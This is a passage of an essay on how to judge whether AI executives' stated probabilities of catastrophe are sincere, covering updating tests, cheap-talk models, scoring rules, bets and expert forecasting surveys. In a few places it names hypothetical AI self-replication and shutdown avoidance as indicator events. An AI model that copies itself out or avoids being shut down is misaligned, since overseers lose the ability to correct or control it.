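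Suppose a year passes without a catastrophe and she learns nothing else. If she had a fixed deadline, such as the end of 2036, only nine years of risk remain and her figure should fall to about 22.8%. If she has a rolling horizon and always means "within ten years of today", the period still covers ten years, so her figure should stay at 25%.

| Quiet years so far | Figure for the fixed deadline | Figure for the next ten years | Yearly risk implied by still saying 25% for the fixed deadline |
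|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 22.8% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 25% | 5.6% |
| 9 | 2.8% | 25% | 25% |

An executive who repeats 25% for a rolling horizon implies that the risk hasn't changed. If she repeats it for a fixed deadline, she implies that the remaining years look more dangerous than they used to, and about twice as dangerous after five years without a catastrophe.

A figure without a deadline, like each of Amodei's, is harder to interpret. If nearly all the danger lies in the next ten years, a quiet year should lower the figure about as much as it would lower one with a fixed deadline. If the danger is spread over centuries, a quiet year should hardly change it.

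Most people who worry about AI expect the risk to grow as the technology improves, so a constant yearly rate is only a convenient assumption. If an executive thinks all the danger comes after 2030, getting through 2027 without a catastrophe shouldn't lower her figure. Paul Christiano's forecasts from September 2026 are unusual because they give some idea of the timing. He put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, which leaves 11% for the second and third years. If the first year passes without a catastrophe and he learns nothing else, his figure for the original three-year deadline should fall to about 11.5%, which is that 11% divided by the 96% chance he gave of getting through the first year.

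Changes of this size are easy to miss. Someone who thinks in round numbers could honestly say 25% two years in a row, even with a fixed deadline. An unchanged figure after five quiet years would be much harder to explain without saying that the danger had grown.

### A test that doesn't require knowing the evidence

Outsiders rarely know what an executive has seen inside the company, so they can't check each update directly. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin got around this problem in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) by using the rule about averages to test whether someone changes their mind too much or too little. Their test applies to a forecast stream, the dated series of answers one person gives to one unchanged question.

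Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the stated probability. A change from 10% to 30% counts as 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability. It is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should on average be becoming more certain.

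Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft illustrates this with two tosses of a fair coin. A forecaster starts with a 25% probability that both will land heads, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875.

- If the first toss is tails, which happens half the time, she goes to 0% and stays there. The movement is 0.0625.
- If the first toss is heads, she goes to 50%, and the second toss takes her to either 0% or 100%. The movement is 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125.

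The average of 0.0625 and 0.3125 is 0.1875, exactly the uncertainty she started with.

In the proof, a figure goes from p to q, and the movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). Today's credence equals the average of tomorrow's, so q equals p on average and the expression averages zero.

Someone who starts at 10% should therefore expect total movement of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, by the time the question is settled. If an executive says 10%, 30%, 10% and 30% in four successive years, her total movement is already 0.12, a third more than she should have expected.

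That proves very little. Movement can't be negative, so if it averages 0.09, it can reach 0.12 at most 75% of the time (Markov's inequality). Otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 0.09. The average therefore allows for as many as 75% of rational forecasters moving this much, though the actual share may be lower.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested a stricter check that limits each swing separately. Someone at 10% has at most a one-in-three chance of reaching 30%. From there, she has at most a seven-in-nine chance of falling back to 10%, because her credence that there will be no catastrophe has to rise from 70% to 90%. A second rise to 30% again has at most a one-in-three chance. Multiplying these three limits gives at most about a 9% chance of the whole zigzag, and one more fall and rise would reduce that to about 2%.

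The stricter limit, though, is a fair test only for a listener who decided in advance to look for swings between 10% and 30%. Someone who notices the zigzag afterwards would have been just as struck by many other patterns, and the chance of seeing some striking pattern is higher than the chance of seeing this one.

Augenblick and Rabin's test allows for every possible pattern, so rejecting a stream of forecasts takes much more movement. For a single stream that starts at 10%, the threshold for rejection with 95% confidence is total movement of 1.64, which is equivalent to 41 swings of 20 points. An executive who answered every three months would take more than ten years to make that many swings.

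### How real forecasters change their minds

Honest people often fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half, which suggests a personal habit. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part rather than for accuracy, but the volunteers had no obvious reason to misstate their beliefs.

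The economists found smaller errors in sports. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much during matches, and an algorithm's estimates of baseball teams' chances of winning moved about 7% too little.

Imprecise answers can also produce excess movement, because the test counts random variation as a change of mind. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that imprecision could explain the volunteers' results only if answers near 50% typically varied by about 13 points in either direction, which they considered implausible. Variation that large is quite plausible for p(doom), since Christiano said his own answers could vary by more than that from one day to the next. An executive whose answers varied that much could fail the test without having misled anyone.

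Accurate forecasters tend to change their figures often, but not by much. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 people in a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. On a typical question, participants gave an initial figure and changed it once, by about 20 points. The most accurate 2% each season were named superforecasters. After that, they gave about five figures per question and changed them by an average of 11 points. People who more often re-entered the same figure were slightly less accurate.

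The best forecasters needed only small changes because their first figures were good, so their record is not a reason for others to make smaller changes. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with larger or smaller changes, they found that 65% of people would have scored better on their final forecasts if they had moved further, and only 25% if they had moved less. Most people were updating too little, although correcting this for everyone would have improved accuracy by well under 1%.

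The same forecasters also moved too much on average by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, which seems to contradict the finding that they updated too little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a possible explanation. It found, in experiments and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone who does both will change their figure with every headline and still be slow to accept the right answer. An executive might raise their figure sharply after one startling demonstration and barely change it after a careful study showing that the same behaviour is common.

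Small updates may also be less appropriate for AI than for geopolitics. The tournament's questions typically stayed open for about three months, and much of the relevant news was subtle. Atanasov and colleagues warned that their results might not apply in fields such as drug trials, where a few announcements carry most of the information. If AI is like that, a sincere and capable forecaster may have to change their estimate sharply after a single discovery.

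### Why a steady figure is weak evidence too

A figure that never changes is harder to judge than one that changes a lot. Augenblick and Rabin proved that nobody can reject a single stream of forecasts as irrational for moving too little, because a rational person may go a long time without seeing important evidence. Someone who ignores relevant evidence can also pass the test. An executive could repeat a rehearsed 25% for years, and the test would detect nothing until the question was settled.

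A sincere executive's figure may stay the same because the forecast has a rolling horizon, because good and bad news cancelled out, or because the executive's estimate changed too little to affect a round number.

An executive also has reasons to repeat a figure after her belief has changed. If she is known for saying 25%, she can repeat it without thinking about the question again, and it no longer makes news. If she lowered it to 15%, people might accuse her of reassuring investors, and raising it to 40% would make headlines. Carlsmith suspects that embarrassment, status and loyalty to a group do more than faulty reasoning to stop people from changing their minds fast enough. Atanasov and colleagues mention a similar habit among politicians, who usually say their views have evolved rather than changed.

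A speaker who always distorts her figure in the same way can also pass the test. Suppose an executive's credence goes from 20% to 50% and then to 30%, but she always states half of it, so the public hears 10%, 25% and 15%. If the changes in her credence average zero, so do the changes in half of it. Until somebody knows whether the catastrophe happened, her public figures will look like those of a sincere person whose credence is half as high.

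### What data would give the test power

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a forecaster who breaks the rule. Augenblick and Rabin estimated it by simulating forecasters who overreacted moderately to each piece of evidence. With 10 forecast streams, the test detected the overreaction about 10% of the time, hardly more than the roughly 5% of the time it would wrongly flag rational forecasters. The detection rate rose to 23% with 30 streams and 62% with 100.

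They also recommend using their main test only when the total movement across all the streams is at least 3. Someone who starts at 10% on each question will average 0.09 of movement per question by the time it is settled, so she would need about 33 questions. If she started at 25% each time, 16 would be enough.

No executive can supply that much data about the end of the world. The test would need forecasts of several related events, most with outcomes that would be known within a year or two, such as whether a company will report that one of its models has copied itself to an outside computer. Each question would have to keep the same wording, since a change in the answer caused by new wording would count as movement.

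An executive who chooses when to speak can stay silent in the months when her figure would be awkward. Augenblick and Rabin showed that this kind of selection doesn't bias the test once the outcome is known and included in the stream, but a forecast about 2036 will have no outcome for years. Asking on regular dates that the speaker can't choose would solve the problem, and asking more often would reveal swings that an annual interview misses.

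Adding more executives would be of limited help, because the same news can move all their forecasts. If ten of them became more worried after the same discovery, their ten streams of forecasts would contain little more information than one. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this problem in the geopolitical data by treating forecasts of the same event as related. The questions put to executives should therefore cover events that don't all depend on the same piece of news.

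The rule about averages also allows a more direct test of sincerity. Augenblick and Rabin point out that their test is one of many based on the rule, and that different tests are better at finding different errors. A sincere person's credence shouldn't, on average, move in a direction she could have predicted from what she already knew, and an executive knows when her company plans to sell shares. If executives' figures regularly fell before planned share sales and rose again afterwards, new evidence about AI would be an unlikely explanation. A fall before one sale could easily be a coincidence, so the test would require executives' figures from before and after many sales at several companies.

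## What would make a false answer costly

An executive who believes the chance of catastrophe is 25% but tells the public it is 5% faces no penalty. Nobody can observe what she believes, and the outcome may be years away. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and they have worked out how much a listener can learn from them. They have also designed ways to penalize false answers, but most of these work badly when the question is whether everyone will die.

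### What gets through when talk is cheap

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message itself doesn't affect either one's payoff, the receiver can't check it, and the two want somewhat different actions. Crawford and Sobel showed that under these conditions the sender reveals, at best, which of several ranges the truth lies in.

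Suppose a regulator thinks any risk from 0% to 100% is equally likely and wants rules as strict as the true risk warrants. An executive knows the risk but wants rules suited to a risk 10 points higher, perhaps because strict rules would hurt her smaller rivals more than her own company. If the regulator took exact figures at face value, she would say 30% when she believed 20%. If he learned to subtract 10 points, she would say 40%, so he could not reliably infer her belief from any exact figure.

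Suppose an executive wants a regulator to act on a probability 10 points higher than the one she believes. She can still have reason to tell him truthfully whether her estimate is "low", meaning below 30%, or "high", meaning above it. The regulator prepares for the middle of the band he hears, which is 15% for "low" and 65% for "high". If she believes 20%, she wants him to act on 30%. "Low" misses that by 15 points and "high" by 35, so she truthfully says "low". If she believes 35%, she wants him to act on 45%, and "high" is closer. At most two bands can work when their wishes differ by 10 points. A difference of 2 points would allow five bands, and with a difference of 25 points or more he could learn nothing from her.

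MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that a sender can tell a receiver everything if their interests match exactly, and nothing if one's gain is always the other's loss. Executives and the public fall between these extremes, since both want to survive but only the executives own the shares. The model predicts coarse messages in such cases, and Sam Altman's "very low" is one. Dario Amodei's 25% looks more exact, but a cautious listener might infer only that he is among the more worried executives.

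Lying has some consequence for the speaker in most business statements. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik describes a scale that runs from cheap talk, where lying has no direct penalty, to statements that people can withhold but not falsify. Course slides from Duke University (2025) suggest that managers' earnings forecasts may be close to cheap talk, because American law has a "safe harbor" that protects many honest forecasts from lawsuits if they turn out wrong. Even so, investors see the actual earnings within months. An executive's stated probability of extinction is even closer to cheap talk because it has no such early check.

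### Motives to overstate and to understate

Unlike the regulator in the example, people listening to real executives don't know which way the executives are biased, because almost every audience can reward either a high figure or a low one.

| Audience | What a high figure can bring | What a low figure can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Press and public | Attention and a reputation for candour | Fewer protests |
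| Investors | The impression of an immensely powerful product | Less fear that governments will ban it |
| Legislators | Rules that a large company can afford and a small one can't | No moratorium |
| Recruits | Researchers who want to work on the danger | Engineers who would rather not think about it |
| Courts | Evidence that the company warned people | No admission that it foresaw the harm |

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives examples of forecasts that served purposes other than describing the future. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, built a reputation by advertising the predictions that came true. Louis XI of France was planning to execute his astrologer and asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king.

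An executive who says 10% may believe 5% and have doubled it to get attention, or believe 20% and have halved it to calm investors. A listener who thinks these equally likely should guess the average, 12.5%. That is close to what she said, but her true figure could be half or twice her answer.

### Paying people for accuracy

Forecasting tournaments penalize dishonesty with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they state their true credence. The most common is the Brier score, where lower is better. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast.

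Someone who believes 25% and says 25% has a one-in-four chance of scoring 0.75², or 0.5625, and a three-in-four chance of scoring 0.25², or 0.0625. Her expected score is 0.1875. If she says 5% instead, her possible scores are 0.9025 and 0.0025, and her expected score rises to 0.2275. The lie worsens her expected score by 0.04, the square of the 20-point gap between her belief and her answer. The same formula holds for any belief and any answer, so an honest answer always gives the best expected score.

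Squaring the difference keeps the rule from rewarding her for denying a risk she believes in. If the penalty were the plain difference, an honest answer of 25% would have an average penalty of 0.375, and an answer of 0% only 0.25.

Still, 0.04 is a small penalty on a scale that runs to 1, and the penalty is even smaller when the believed and stated probabilities are both low. An executive who believes the risk is 1% but says 0.01% understates it a hundredfold, and her penalty is about 0.0001.

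The penalty for a false answer is tiny compared with an executive's commercial interests. Suppose a sponsor offers her $1 million and deducts $1 million times her Brier score. If she believes the probability is 25% but says 5%, she should expect to lose $40,000. If she owns $10 billion of her company's shares and the reassuring answer raises their price by 0.1%, she gains $10 million. The sponsor would have to offer $250 million to offset that gain, and far more if she also hoped to avoid a new law.

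*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 schemes for getting truthful answers. They share a related weakness, which is that the basic model assumes respondents care only about their reward, not about how the information is used. Lehmann points out that an adviser who wants to influence the decision has an additional reason to mislead and needs a different kind of incentive. This applies to AI executives talking about extinction, since they also want to influence decisions.

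### Nobody collects after extinction

Forecasters who understate the chance of extinction can't be penalized if it happens, which is a worse problem than small penalties. Lehmann describes an employee who must estimate the chance that her firm will go bankrupt this quarter and is paid for accuracy when the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm won't pay her, so she loses nothing by reporting a chance of zero.

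The executive who believes in a 25% risk of extinction is in the same position. Her score affects her only if people survive, which she thinks is 75% likely. If they do, an honest answer of 25% earns a penalty of 0.0625, so her expected penalty is about 0.047. An answer of 0% earns no penalty, so the Brier score, which normally rewards honesty, here rewards the most reassuring answer.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered forecasting tournaments, scores forecasts by setting a deadline and waiting. Harford called this "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. Tetlock agrees, and wrote with Karger and Atanasov in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments suit the subject poorly because feedback comes slowly and good early proxies for the outcome are hard to find.

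### Bets paid in advance

One way around the problem is to pay the pessimist first, so that they can spend the money before the catastrophe they predict. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought fears of AI were fanciful, gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" then.

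The break-even odds of such a bet depend on what the money could earn elsewhere. If Yudkowsky could earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. He owes $200 only if the world survives, so he breaks even if the chance of survival is about 65% (129/200) and the chance of doom is about 35%.

| Yearly return above inflation | Chance of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
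|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Caplan called the bet primarily a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that return anyone could double $100 in thirteen years without betting.

The bet is less informative than it looks in the table. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and in either case he would owe nothing if everyone died. The bank loan would be the better deal whatever he believed about AI. So a pessimist who accepts Caplan's terms must have poor access to credit or want something besides the money.

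Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is the best-known wager on the end of the world, but by Yudkowsky's own account it is poor evidence of what he believed. He explained below the post that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan had won all of his, and that he was jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to humanity's benefit. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

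Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a second wager with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if people survive. Doubling the money in under four years is a return of at least 19% a year, so the chance of doom must be nearly 50% for Colbourn to come out ahead. Caplan also complained that he had never met a believer in AI doom who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last few years.

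His complaint has some force against people who think doom is nearly certain, but much less against an executive who puts the chance at 10% or 25%. Someone who would normally lend or borrow at 2% above inflation, but expects a 25% chance of extinction within ten years, should be willing to borrow at up to about 5% above inflation. At a 10% chance, the limit is about 3.1%, an increase of about one point. Ordinary borrowers' limits differ by more than that for reasons such as age and job security, so nobody could detect a belief in a 10% risk from an executive's mortgage. She would also expect to have to repay the loan, since she thinks survival is much more likely than extinction.

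Prepayment is even less of an incentive for a billionaire, because it works by letting the pessimist enjoy extra money before the catastrophe, and the head of a large AI company already has more than she could spend by 2030.

People can avoid some of these difficulties by betting on an outcome that leaves both sides able to collect. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. At four-to-one odds, his side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%, but it probably needs to believe the chance is slightly higher, because $240,000 would matter less to them in a suddenly much richer country.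 The side an executive took in such a bet would reveal something about how fast she expects AI to change the economy, but little about whether she expects the change to be fatal.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes another approach, in which organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median answer. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully should do the same, because careful research is the best guide to what they will say. The organisers can pay everyone without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

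Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 for coming closest to the outcomes. A second could win the same prize for coming closest to the answers of 17 superforecasters. A third was entered in a lottery instead. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than the third. On another measure, which accounted for how wide a range of outcomes each person allowed, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

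That is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But Lehmann notes that the set-up was unusually favourable, because ordinary participants had good reason to think that superforecasters' answers were close to the truth. Experts who have to predict one another's answers might not have the same reason to think those answers are accurate.

Karger and colleagues list four ways in which the method could fail.

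- Forecasters may expect the other group to be biased, and copy the bias.
- They may ignore something that only they know.
- They may all settle on a lazy answer, since three people who each say "zero" agree perfectly.
- They may have friends in the other group and agree their answers in advance.

The proposed remedy for private knowledge in reciprocal scoring is to use large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only about a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it, so a forecaster who finds it should take it into account. The remedy doesn't work for an executive, whose most valuable information is in internal test results that no outsider can find. If those results have convinced her that the risk is 25%, and she expects a panel of outsiders to say 3%, reciprocal scoring rewards her for saying 3%, so the public would learn what she expects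 the panel to say but nothing about the tests.

For the same reason, skill at predicting other people's answers is weak evidence of being right. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that in a forecasting tournament, the superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while those who were worst put it at 7%. The first group may have understood the arguments better, but people who hold the usual opinion also find it easier to guess what others think.

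### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at MIT, published the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme that tries to draw out private opinions instead of penalising them. Each person says what they think and predicts how many other people will give each answer. The scheme then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Imagine asking a laboratory's staff whether the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. If 40% say yes, but the average prediction was that 25% would, "yes" is surprisingly common. Everyone who said yes earns the logarithm of 40/25, or about 0.47. Everyone who said no earns the logarithm of 60/75, or about −0.22. (Prelec uses a particular kind of average and adds a second reward for predicting well.)

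People can expect to score better by answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as a clue to other people's. Someone who is privately worried will tend to think worry is more common than her calm colleagues do. She should therefore expect their predictions to make the average prediction of "yes" answers too low, and expect "yes" to score well. The argument depends on the assumption that everyone started with the same background beliefs and differs only in what they have learned since.

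Some experiments with truth-detecting scores look impressive. In one that Lehmann describes, people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people who had to pay gave 44%. When the researchers told another group that a truth-detecting score would reward honest answers, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In a similar study, 81% of participants said they would vote to fund a public good, compared with 40% when the vote was real. The same kind of announcement lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

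In most of these studies, however, the researchers told participants that honesty would pay without explaining how, so they tested the announcement and not the scoring. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". It works on people who trust the researcher. An executive would have her lawyers read the rules, and they would find that participants can earn just as much by agreeing on a false answer.

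In an experiment with peer prediction, a method closely related to the truth serum, players who repeated the game soon coordinated on false answers that paid better than truthful ones. Players who received a flat fee were more truthful. After reviewing the evidence, Lehmann could not yet recommend such schemes for science, policy or business.

The chief executives of the leading AI companies would be especially poor subjects. The original scheme needs a large crowd, but there are only a few of them, and they know each other and each other's public positions. Their employees would suit it better, because several hundred researchers answering anonymously have little to gain by lying and would find it hard to coordinate. Their answers could show whether Jacob Coxon was right about how worried people inside the companies are, but not whether a particular chief executive means what he says.

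### Questions that resolve soon

A sponsor can also score forecasts of events nearer than extinction. It can use indicator questions, which resolve soon and whose answers should change the probability of a later catastrophe. Harford describes a new project, with Tetlock's involvement, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses are common enough to observe and may reveal something about the larger ones.

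Suppose an executive thinks there is a 40% chance that, by the end of 2027, some company will lose control of an AI system for at least a week. She puts the chance of eventual catastrophe at 50% if that happens and 8.3% if it doesn't. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then about 25%, since 40% of 50 is 20 and 60% of 8.3 is about 5.

If she wants to tell the public 5%, she can keep her answers consistent in two ways. She can understate the chance of the incident, which a scoring rule would penalize within about a year. Or she can report that chance truthfully and claim that catastrophe is only 10% likely after an incident and under 2% likely without one. Those answers also imply a 5% chance overall, but no scoring rule can penalize them.

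Indicator questions therefore penalize only some lies, but they do put an executive on record about how she will react. If she has said the incident would raise her figure from 5% to 10%, and she raises it to 40% when the incident happens, she has to explain why she misjudged how much an event she had already considered would matter. An executive who had given her real figures could point to them.

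### Executives' short-term forecasts

Executives already make many forecasts that resolve soon, mostly about how quickly AI will improve.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, "probably next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
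| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Wrong or late, depending on the definition |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not yet due |
| Altman, October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI doing most or all of what software engineers do | July 2026 to January 2027 | Final deadline not yet reached |

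Amodei made the forecast about code at an event in Washington on 10 March 2025. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. He expected programmers to keep deciding what the software should do.

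Six months after Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. A month later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read the forecast more generously, counting only Anthropic's code, and still doubted that AI was writing 90% of it. Fortune (2025) reported that by December Amodei was saying he had never meant to imply that companies would use the code without a human checking it, and that he had not been far off for Anthropic. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) conceded that AI might well be generating 90% of new lines of code by then, although the blogger had expected to laugh at the forecast.

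Amodei was right about the direction and seems to have been too early by some months. How badly he did depends on what he meant by "the code" and how sure he was, and he specified neither. If he was 80% sure and a judge ruled in September 2025 that his prediction hadn't come true, his Brier score would be 0.64. If the judge accepted a looser definition and ruled that it had, his score would be 0.04.

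The Nobel forecast is better because he gave a probability. He told the same audience that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and do any remote work that people do, in "another two years, three years, maybe four years", with "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence". At 75%, his Brier score would be about 0.06 if the forecast comes true and 0.56 if it doesn't. The autumn's mathematical results show AI at that level in one field, but his forecast requires it to reach that level in many fields and to do tasks that take people months.

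Amodei's deadline has varied with the occasion. In the Davos transcript published in *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026), the moderator recalled him saying in Paris in 2025 that such a model would exist by 2026 or 2027, a year or more earlier than the latest date he gave in Washington. Asked in January 2026 whether he stood by the prediction, he said he didn't think it would turn out to be "that far off", and that the model could easily take a few years. He also thought AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. Anyone judging him strictly would need to choose one of these deadlines first.

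Altman's forecast had a clear date, but he only called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reported that the company announced one in early September. OpenAI said the system could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was relying on its own metrics. Altman was probably right, but his company set the goal, worked towards it and judged whether it had been met.

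Musk's two forecasts were more clearly wrong. Tesla had no robotaxis in service at the end of 2020. Musk made his forecast about superhuman AI in an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, where he also gave a looser limit of two years. Amodei, who is not a sceptic, still thought in January 2026 that AI better than people at everything was probably one or two years away.

All the missed predictions were for too much too soon. An enthusiast who believes his own deadlines and a salesman who doesn't would both make these mistakes, so the mistakes don't show whether an executive believes his dates for catastrophe. They are some reason to expect those dates to be too early as well.

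A good forecasting record wouldn't show that an executive's stated probability of catastrophe is sincere. He could be well calibrated about AI's abilities because customers and reporters can check those forecasts within a year or two, and because he needs accurate ones to decide how many chips to buy and whom to hire. Neither reason applies to the chance of extinction.

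## What repeated forecasting surveys have found

Interviewers rarely ask the same executive the same question about AI catastrophe twice. Researchers have been asking other people repeated questions for several years. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit where Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger do much of their work, asks experts precisely defined questions about AI. Two older surveys, of company finance chiefs and American central bankers, collect economic forecasts from people who have a stake in the outcome or some power over it.

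### How little argument moves a forecast

The institute's first large project was the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could earn money for persuading others. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

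| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the figures for all causes, and the full report gives those for AI. The experts in the two AI rows are AI specialists. They considered extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the institute's findings, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others.

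Most of the tournament's participants stuck to their forecasts after hearing strong objections, though few had a public position to protect. An executive who repeats her figure a month after hearing such objections is therefore not necessarily protecting her public position.

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which checked forecasts on the questions whose answers were by then known. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, superforecasters had on average put a 9.7% probability on the AI advances that took place, and experts 24.6%. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. People who did well on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction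 than people who did badly, so the results gave neither side much reason to defer to the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out what would change people's minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply and had them work together for eight weeks in 2023. In this method, which gives the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* its title, opponents cooperate to identify what their dispute depends on. At the end, the concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

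The participants looked for indicator questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether an organisation that tests AI models would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups by about one percentage point, from roughly 20. If that is typical, two sincere people could see the same test result and still disagree almost as much as before.

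The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed much less about the long run. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. A large part of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could cause serious harm and how severe that harm could be.

The definition of existential catastrophe also kept the sceptics' figure low. It required either extinction or a million-year collapse in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. A permanent dictatorship over billions of reasonably prosperous people would not have counted.

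In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for indicators by interviewing 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters. In a conditional tree, an expert names an event that would change her estimate of the risk, imagines it has happened, and then names the next event that would change it. The interviews produced 75 questions.

### Who answers the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

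The tournament and the disagreement study each ended after a few months. Since June 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members receive five or six new questions about once a month. The panel is due to continue until 2028.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, can win prizes for accuracy, and typically spend 44 minutes on each survey.

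Twenty of the industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. But employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited and only 8% of those who answered. The institute gives their answers more weight to correct for this, which barely changes the results. Weighting can't correct for differences between the employees who answered and those who didn't. If confidentiality agreements kept away the employees with the most alarming inside knowledge, the results would not include their views.

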